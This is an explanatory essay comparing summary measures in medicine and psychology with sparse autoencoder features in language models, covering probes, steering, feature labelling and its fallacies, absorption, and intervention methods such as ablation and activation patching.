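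Using more groups would recover most of this loss if there were only one measure, but the diabetes groups summarise five. If the five measures were unrelated and the analyst made four groups by splitting two of them at the median, the groups would retain 64% of the variance in those two measures and none in the other three. Real clusters retain somewhat more variance because the measures are correlated.

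The groups also have to be the same for every outcome. A regression can give age a large weight when predicting one complication and a small weight when predicting another. K-means weights the standardised measures equally and uses no outcome data.

Grouping patients would lose little information if those within each type were nearly alike. Dennis and colleagues give the example of single-gene diabetes, where a genetic test identifies separate subtypes that need different treatments. The type 2 groups performed poorly, which suggests that patients within them still differ in ways that matter.

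### What the groups might add

A group could still be useful alongside the continuous measures. The usual test is to add it to a model that already contains them:

gain = R²(measures and groups) − R²(measures alone)

Group membership is calculated from the measures, so it can't contain new information about the patient. It can improve predictions only if the simpler model uses the measures badly, for example by assuming that risk rises in a straight line with age when it rises faster in old people who are also obese.

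Li and colleagues found some gain of this kind. The continuous measures usually fitted the data better than the groups did, but adding the groups significantly improved models of BMI, HbA1c, blood pressure, treatment and one measure of kidney function. They judged the improvement by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, which doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to matter to a patient. The gain might also disappear if the continuous measures were modelled more flexibly. In Lugner and colleagues' study, letting each measure have a curved effect raised the concordance for death only from 0.77 to 0.78, but that model did not let the measures interact.

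Defenders of the groups also point to uses other than prediction. The review *Type 2 Diabetes* accepts the practical appeal of predicting particular outcomes from particular measures, but suggests that recognising subcategories may still have benefits. One possible benefit is in forming hypotheses about causes. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a well-known genetic variant for type 2 diabetes was associated with three of the groups but not with the insulin-resistant one. This was the only one of 77 such comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but it gives researchers a specific difference to investigate.

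Groups are also easier to talk about than regression weights. A doctor can tell a patient that she has insulin-resistant diabetes and should have her kidneys checked. But the names can mislead, as in Li and colleagues' data, where a group called mild had more than twice the stroke risk of the obesity-related group, probably in large part because its members were 14 to 19 years older on average.

In 2025 some researchers still favoured using the groups to guide treatment, for example in the review *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus*. The American Diabetes Association's standards of care for that year instead based the choice of drugs largely on a patient's heart disease, kidney disease, weight and blood glucose, which is closer to what Dennis and colleagues recommended. A trial that randomly assigned patients to have their treatment chosen either by group or by a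 model of continuous measures would test the two approaches more directly than a reanalysis of older trials.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Like the diabetes groups, an SAE's features can't add information to the data they are computed from, in this case the activation. They could still make the activation's information easier to use, for instance by letting a researcher detect a concept from fewer labelled examples.

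The simpler predictor is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train directly on the activations. From texts labelled as true or false, it learns one weight for each number in the activation. An SAE probe instead learns one weight for each of a selected set of feature strengths.

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on more than 100 classification datasets. They included conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, such as few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but with enough datasets any reasonable method will sometimes do better. The researchers therefore also tested whether adding SAE probes improved a toolkit of ordinary methods, which is equivalent to adding the diabetes groups to the continuous measures. When they chose the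 best method using validation data, having SAE probes among the options did not consistently improve the results.

Other studies have reported better results for SAE classifiers, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results on Gemma models from a comparison with probes that used only the last token's activation. In Kantamneni's study, SAE probes that combined information from many tokens also had an advantage at first, but it shrank when ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The two studies differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the positive results came from a weak baseline.

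In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAE probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe was almost perfect, while SAE probes did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Performance on these is especially important for a safety monitor because attackers can change their wording. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

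### Steering with features or simple directions

Researchers can also compare ways of steering a model towards a concept. In a simple method called difference-in-means, they average the model's activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and add the resulting direction to the model's activations.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs with such methods on two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

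score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so an answer that only repeats the name of a bridge gets nothing. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. In a separate test of detecting concepts, difference-in-means was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive on either task. However, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so wrong descriptions could explain some of the SAEs' failures.

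In 2026 Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering the output language of Llama 3.1 8B. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the activations and 42.3 on SAE features, using a measure that combined the right language with a relevant answer. The simple procedure worked much better as a whole, but the SAE's features may not be the only reason, because the best settings used layer 20 for the activations and layer 25 for the SAE, and the two methods did not have the same layers available.

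Dana Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that many SAE features have little effect on the model's output. They found that selecting features with a strong effect made SAEs two to three times better at steering and competitive with some supervised methods. The earlier comparisons may therefore have underestimated SAEs, though researchers still need to compare the selected features with equally well-tuned simple directions.

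Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by testing automatic descriptions of its features, and its steering with AxBench's method. Across all pairs of SAEs, Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.298, on a scale where 1 means the more interpretable SAE always steers better and −1 means it always steers worse. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

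The relation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was not distinguishable from zero among the least sparse. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the relation with interpretability disappeared. Because the study compared averages for whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are better or worse for steering.

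### Discovering concepts without labels

Every probe in these comparisons had to be trained on labelled examples, so someone had to know the concept beforehand. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks, for example, can look for features that predict clicks and then read the headlines that activate them.

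This is a good reason not to judge SAEs only by their performance on known concepts, and it resembles the argument that diabetes groups help researchers form hypotheses. But researchers can also look for hypotheses with simpler methods, such as using a topic model or asking a language model to read the headlines and suggest explanations. Rajiv Movva, Peng and colleagues compared their SAE method with alternatives like these in 2025. They reported that it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses on real datasets and needed much less computation than recent methods based on language models.

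Once researchers can describe a concept they found through an SAE feature, they can label new examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it. The probe may work better than the original feature.

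## Naming a component and testing the name

Researchers can train a probe for a concept found through an SAE only if they have described the concept correctly. Naming a component also makes a claim about it. Spearman's correlations would have been the same if he had called his factor "schooling", but readers would have drawn different conclusions. Psychologists have warned about misleading names for more than a century.

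### The jingle and jangle fallacies

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming two things are the same because they have the same name. For example, two questionnaires may both have "anxiety" in their titles, although one asks about worrying thoughts and the other about a racing heart. In 1927 Truman Kelley, a psychologist and statistician, added the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming two things are different because they have different names. He had in mind tests of intelligence and school achievement, which he thought measured largely the same thing.

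Grit may be a recent example of the jangle fallacy. Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. In 2017 Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. After correction for measurement error, grit correlated at 0.84 with conscientiousness, one of the Big Five, so the two share about 71% of their variance.

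The name "grit" may also involve the jingle fallacy, because the two parts of the questionnaire give different results. Perseverance of effort correlated with conscientiousness at 0.83, but consistency of interests at only 0.61, and Credé and colleagues did not find support for treating the two as parts of one higher-order trait. Perseverance still helped to predict academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness, so it could be a useful measure even if it is just one part of conscientiousness.

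In 2025 Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata used language embeddings to look for both fallacies across hundreds of psychological scales. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Two scales with similar names but dissimilar questions may be a case of the jingle fallacy, and two with different names but similar questions may be a case of the jangle fallacy. The embeddings also helped predict how people's scores on the scales correlate.

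*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes some of the results from a dataset of 459 scales as plausible on their face, but notes that the cut-off for calling something a fallacy was largely arbitrary. A stricter cut-off would give fewer fallacies, so the count doesn't mean much. The method is more useful for choosing pairs of scales to give to the same people.

### Two traits measured in two ways

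In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing names by measuring several traits with several methods. They arranged the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with a row and a column for each combination of trait and method.

Suppose a company measures its employees' diligence and sociability, each by a self-rating and by a colleague's rating. Each score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method, because some people rate themselves or their colleagues generously on everything. In the table, the good measures load 0.7 on their trait and 0.5 on their method, while the poor ones load 0.4 on their trait and 0.8 on their method. The traits and methods are all unrelated.

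| Pair of measures | What they share | Correlation, good measures | Correlation, poor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence by self-rating and by colleague | The trait | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Sociability by self-rating and by colleague | The trait | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Diligence and sociability, both by self-rating | The method | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Diligence and sociability, both by colleague | The method | 0.25 | 0.64 |
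| Diligence by self-rating, sociability by colleague | Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the measures are good, measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of a trait convergent validity, and a measure's distinctness from measures of other traits discriminant validity.

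A psychologist with only the poor self-ratings would see a correlation of 0.64 between diligence and sociability. She might extract a factor and name it "good character", even though it would mostly reflect how generously people rate themselves.

Studies of grit have the same weakness, because most of them measure both grit and conscientiousness with self-report questionnaires. Some of the 0.84 correlation could come from this shared method, but probably not most of it, since self-ratings of different Big Five traits usually correlate much less strongly.

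### Topics and intruders

Analysts usually judged topic models by how well the models predicted the words in new documents. In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues tested whether the models that predicted best also had the topics that made the most sense to people.

In their word intrusion test, people saw six words and tried to pick the one that did not belong. Five were the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people shown "storm, wind, senate, rain, hurricane, coast" would pick "senate". If a topic has no recognisable theme, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. In a second test, people read part of a document and picked which of four topics did not belong to it.

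Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on these tests. The models that predicted best often had topics that people found harder to interpret. A topic can improve predictions by grouping words that come from the same source or share a style, even if nobody can give the group a sensible name.

Because tests with people are slow, researchers began to use automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur together. A common one, for words a and b, is:

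NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of passages that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If each word appears in 1% of passages and both appear together in 0.5%, the score is 0.74. Two words that always appear together score 1, even if they are so rare that few readers know them.

In 2021 Alexander Hoyle and colleagues compared automatic coherence scores with human ratings and word intrusion tests for one classical topic model and two based on neural networks. The coherence scores identified a best model in cases where the human tests did not. Researchers had developed the scores for older models and not checked them against people's judgements of the newer ones.

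Word intrusion is also an easy test to pass. An intruder such as "senate" stands out whether the topic is weather in general, hurricanes or coastal damage, so passing shows that the words share a theme but not which label is right.

### How a language model labels a feature

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to name. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical automatic procedure:

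1. A program runs 10 million tokens of text through the network and records where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, a language model reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short label.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the label and decides which of 200 passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.50.

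Step 3 is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

Good labels predict where features are active. A label describing feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing, while a vague label about nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored only 0.68 and 0.56. The scores also correlated moderately with human ratings of the labels (rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing). But labels for the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also scored well, so a high score does not show that the network learned the feature.

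In an earlier and stricter test, the judge had to predict how active a component is at every token. The first large study labelled the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more out of 1, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). SAE features have done better than neurons in direct comparisons, including the one by Paulo and colleagues.

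A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages with the strongest activations, its labels were more specific but often failed on passages where the feature was weakly active. Researchers who score labels only on strongly activating passages will miss this problem.

Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages can also make it look better than it is. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the activating passages and rejects 90% of the others, for a score of 0.90. If the feature is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary passages include 100 that activate it. The judge will find 90 of these but will also wrongly pick 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the passages it picks will activate the feature.

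Some features are easier to name by their effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation. It is active on many kinds of text that could lead to such words, and the label based on that text scored only 0.6 on detection.

### One label for many features

An accurate label can still fail to identify a feature, because it may describe other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features.

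A reader who concludes that the model has one plural-noun feature commits the jingle fallacy. The researchers' notes show that some of the 101 features differ. For example, one was active in algebra and another in several languages.

The 82.1% probably overstates the problem. McCann pooled two models and many layers, and a network may well represent plural nouns in several layers. The researchers had also labelled many features related to grammar, which makes repeated labels more likely. The problem is clearest among features from the same place in a network, such as the ten all labelled "she". McCann expects automatic labels to be worse but did not measure them.

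McCann proposes testing a label against similar features. A judge compares two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and decides which fits the label better. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. This is a test of discriminant validity, which he has not yet run.

He also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it. This correction would be easy to game, because adding a different meaningless word to each label would make them all unique.

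### Features that miss matching text

Someone who reads the label "harmful requests" may assume that the feature is active on all harmful requests. The usual score hardly tests this assumption. If one passage in 10,000 contains a harmful request and the feature misses half of those passages, a random sample of 100 passages that don't activate the feature has only about a 0.5% chance of including one with a harmful request, so the label could still get a perfect score.

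Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses without labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In an SAE with about a million features, they found 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

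In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples, so the quality of the new passages did not explain the failures.

Most well-labelled features therefore passed, but the study left out rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

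Feature absorption explains some of these misses. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

The missing information was in another feature, which was active on "short". Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed this feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. Removing the feature had little effect once they had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

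The sparsity penalty encourages absorption when one concept always implies another. Every "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and for starting with S would need both active on every "short". As with the coloured shapes, one feature that combines both directions has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one appeared only together with another, the SAE's feature for the more common one stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present.

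They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. First letters may not be typical of other concepts, but a feature for deception could have similar gaps, and nobody has a complete list of deceptive sentences to check it against.

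### Features that respond to something else

Features can also be active on text unrelated to their labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined automatically labelled SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Another feature, whose label was about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

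Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself. It activated on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison".

The same layer had five features with different labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured the activity of all five features on each set of terms. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets, when chance would give one. Taking the five labels as evidence of five distinct concepts would be committing the jangle fallacy.

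Ronge and colleagues also found features that fitted their labels well, including one for coffee that worked in English, German and Japanese. They picked their examples, so the study doesn't show how often labels fit. The same caution applies to *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a new labelling method and criticises two existing labels. One was "third-person singular verbs", for a feature that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Weatherby and his co-authors used similar mistakes to support their charge of automated reification.

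### Tests for a name

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected examples. They consider it stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger still if the label also survives difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The table applies these tests, along with Campbell and Fiske's requirement of a second method, to a feature labelled "references to coffee".

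| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out positives | Collects new text about coffee without looking at the feature, and checks whether the feature is active | The label is too broad, or other features have absorbed some cases |
| Near misses | Tries "coffin", "cup of tea" and "coffee-coloured paint" | The feature responds to spelling, phrasing or a wider topic |
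| Rival label | Checks whether "words containing coff" predicts the activity better, and whether the label fits another feature equally well | The name is wrong, or doesn't identify this feature |
| Second method | Compares the feature with a linear probe for coffee, or with people's judgements of the text | The name describes only what this SAE picked up |

The researcher has to choose the held-out positives by the label's meaning. Choosing them from passages where the feature is active, as in ordinary detection, excludes the coffee passages where the feature is inactive.

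For the second method, a researcher could build a small version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with coffee and tea as the traits and an SAE and linear probes as the methods. The coffee feature should correlate more strongly with the coffee probe than with the tea feature. A probe exposed the gap at "short" by recognising a word that the SAE's feature had missed. But a probe and an SAE read the same activations, so they can share errors. Human judgements of the text are more independent, just as a colleague's rating is more independent than a second self-rating.

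A feature that fails these tests may only need a different name. The one that responded to "coffin" might pass if it were named "words containing coff".

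## Intervening on a component

A feature can have an accurate name and still have no effect on what a network does. A researcher can test for an effect by changing the feature and observing the output. The ability to run this test is the best reason to think that the comparison with psychology fails, because anyone who has a model's weights can read and change every number inside it, while psychologists can't set a person's anxiety to a chosen value.

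### Why psychologists rarely change only one thing

On a widely used account of causation, X causes Y if changing X would change Y while everything else that might affect Y stays fixed. In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, Eronen (2020) argues that psychologists can rarely make such a change. Their interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. For example, therapy for insomnia often combines less time in bed with an attempt to change the patient's beliefs about sleep. If the patient's mood then improves, the cause might be better sleep or the new beliefs.

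Psychologists also find it hard to tell what an intervention changed besides its target, because they can't measure mental states reliably enough. They also usually measure average effects in groups, which don't show what causes what in a particular person.

Setting a summary variable to a precise value can have an ambiguous effect, because different combinations of the quantities it summarizes can produce that value. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this with total cholesterol, in a hypothetical example where LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. At a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. A trial of one diet that produced a medium total would find one of these probabilities, but it would not reveal that another diet could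 produce the same total and the other probability.

Some summaries don't have this problem. In a variant of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a probability of 0.3, so a doctor could predict the effect of changing the total without knowing about LDL and HDL.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers change the features of a neural network in three main ways:

- In ablation, they set a feature's strength to zero or to its average value, and check what the network can no longer do.
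- In steering, they add to a feature's strength or fix it at a high value, and check whether the output moves towards the concept.
- In activation patching, they copy a value from one input to another. They might run a model on "The capital of Italy is", save its activation at "Italy", and insert it at "France" in "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the activation at that place carries information that the model uses to answer.

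An SAE complicates all three because it doesn't rebuild activations perfectly. If h is the activation, then h = c + Dz + e, where c + Dz is the SAE's reconstruction and e is its error. To change the feature strengths from z to z′ and leave everything else alone, researchers use this edit:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.5, 1), with one feature for each number. Ablating the second feature subtracts 1 from the activation's second number, which gives (3, 0). Inserting the edited reconstruction instead would give (2.5, 0). This would also change the first number, and any effect on the output could come from that change. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the reconstruction error e solves this problem but doesn't ensure that the edited activation resembles any that the model would produce by itself.

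### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public use this version of Claude for a day, and its answers on many unrelated subjects mentioned the bridge.

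This is good evidence that changing the feature affects Claude's behaviour in a way that fits the feature's name. It doesn't show that Claude relies on the feature at ordinary strengths when it discusses the bridge.

Steering at ten times the normal maximum can also be fat-handed. Suppose the feature's normal maximum is 5 and the researchers fix it at 50. The activation along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the feature would then change by about 50 × 0.1 = 5, as much as if that direction were itself a feature at full strength. Later layers might be responding to several such directions as well as to the bridge.

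### Exchanging one concept for another

Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to the neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

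At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. From this they derived one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, without using an SAE. Moving the activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" now or later.

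To exchange two concepts, the researchers measured the activation's strength along each concept's direction, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6.

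They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. Swapping in the new concept produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case exchanging the animals would directly exchange the answers. To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers and compared the layers at which each exchange worked. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

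Another objection is that many other directions might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built a separate direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this direction into a part made from at most 25 of their word directions and a remainder, then swapped each part on 90 questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
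|---|---|
| The original word directions | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction made from word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the related word directions held at their original strengths | 6% |

The part made from word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the averaged direction's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by changing the word directions in later layers. A researcher who judged directions by the variance they explain, as factor analysts and users of SAEs often do, would have wrongly picked the remainder.

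The same exchange can also affect many tasks. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were already only weakly active.

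Replacing an active concept left some tasks unaffected. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was about equally active in both tasks, so the researchers couldn't tell from its activity alone whether the model was using it.

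These experiments improve on the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because most of them exchange strengths already present in the activation, rather than amplifying one far beyond its normal range, and because they test whether the model gives a specific new answer. They are strong evidence that the models use some of these directions in ordinary reasoning.

The researchers chose directions for their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes what the model reports. The results on intermediate steps and on Spanish are more informative because the method didn't guarantee them. The method only works for concepts that are single tokens, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. They usually made each exchange at every token and across many layers, so the results are weaker evidence of what a direction does at any one token or layer.

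For SAE features, some of the best evidence comes from Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier relied heavily on gender, but after the researchers ablated features they judged to be about gender, it became much more accurate on biographies where profession and gender were unrelated. This shows that people can sometimes choose features by their meaning and correctly predict what removing them will do.

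### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can change the output as predicted even when the network normally computes that output in a different way. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion.

In one small network, for example, an input x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second would but is always zero.

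Suppose inputs 2 and 6 produce the hidden numbers (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6), and a researcher patches from input 6 into input 2 along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers. This adds 2 to both numbers, turning (2, 0, 2) into (4, 2, 2). The output becomes (2 × 2) + 2 = 6, the same as for input 6. The researcher might conclude that the network stores x along this direction, although it uses the third number. The patch has moved information from the first number, which the network ignores, into the second, which it otherwise never uses.

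Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They also argued that the illusions observed in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and tested its directions.

Networks often spread information over many numbers, so the reply is a good reason not to dismiss every direction that includes a part the network ignores. But the small network still shows that a successful patch can lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. They could detect the problem in this case by comparing the patched activation with natural ones, because the patch sets the second number to 2, which never happens on a real input.

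### Features that are in use but seem unnecessary

Ablation can also make a feature that the network uses look unused. Suppose a network classifies a passage as legal text if either a "court" feature or a "statute" feature is active. When both are active, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. A researcher who tested them one at a time might therefore conclude that the network uses neither.

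Backups can also become active only after a component is removed. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often partly compensated. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing related features together, or by holding later layers at their original values so they can't compensate.

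### Features that match a known direction but are never active

A researcher who already has a direction for a concept might look for the SAE feature with the most similar direction and assume it responds to the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this assumption in an artificial network that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. For each of these 22, Bal found the closest SAE feature, presented the known feature by itself 500 times, and checked whether the SAE feature was ever active. If it wasn't, ablating it couldn't have any effect, and Bal called it causally inert.

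In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert. In a well-trained one, 2 of 22 (9%) were.

The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that had passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but the paper's results don't support this. In SAEs with the degraded settings, only about 11% of the known features on average had a match above the threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert matches as having passed. After retraining with stricter control of random variation, 18 features passed and 3 of them (17%) were inert. The 77% is therefore mostly evidence that poor matches are often inactive.

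The two failures in the well-trained SAE are more interesting because their directions matched almost perfectly. The artificial network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy models did. The SAE learned one feature for each pair. Its encoder sets negative strengths to zero, so this feature was active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Bal had ignored the sign when matching directions and so counted both members as found.

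These features were useless for detecting the second member of the pair but could still steer it. When Bal pushed them in the negative direction, the missing feature's output rose by 203 times the average change in the other features' outputs in one case and 310 times in the other. So a feature that works for steering may not work for monitoring, and researchers need to test it for each use. Checking the sign would have revealed both false matches without any intervention.

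Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. Bal lowered the match threshold to 0.5 because the concept directions were estimates, but only 7 concepts had a match above it. One of those 7 matches was inert, but 7 is too few to estimate how often matches are inert. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the closest match was weak evidence that it represented any of them.

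### Can discovery scores predict the effect of an intervention?

Researchers usually find features by scoring how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, then intervene on the highest-scoring ones. The preprint *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose two numbers inside a network are always equal on natural text. The network's output might depend only on the first, only on the second, or on their average. Natural observations would look the same in all three cases, so no correlation could distinguish them. But changing the first number alone would affect the output differently in each case.

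A researcher with access to the network can calculate how steeply the output rises or falls as each number changes, called the gradient. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention like this:

estimated effect = average of (change in the activation × gradient of the output)

If an ablation lowers the activation along some direction by 2, and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit in that direction, the estimated effect on the output is −0.2. The estimate is accurate for small changes but can be inaccurate for large ones, because the gradient, here 0.1, may change as the activation changes.

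They tested this on four combinations of model and SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted whether it would rise or fall with 91–97% accuracy, compared with only 17–35% for linear probes. The probes may have done worse than guessing because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only on earlier tokens. Features chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation.

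In one example, Gemma 2 assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common such differences are.

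A researcher with a network's weights has a clear advantage over a psychologist with only test scores, who is limited to correlations. The researcher can calculate a gradient and then check it by making the change, but must first choose which direction to calculate it for.

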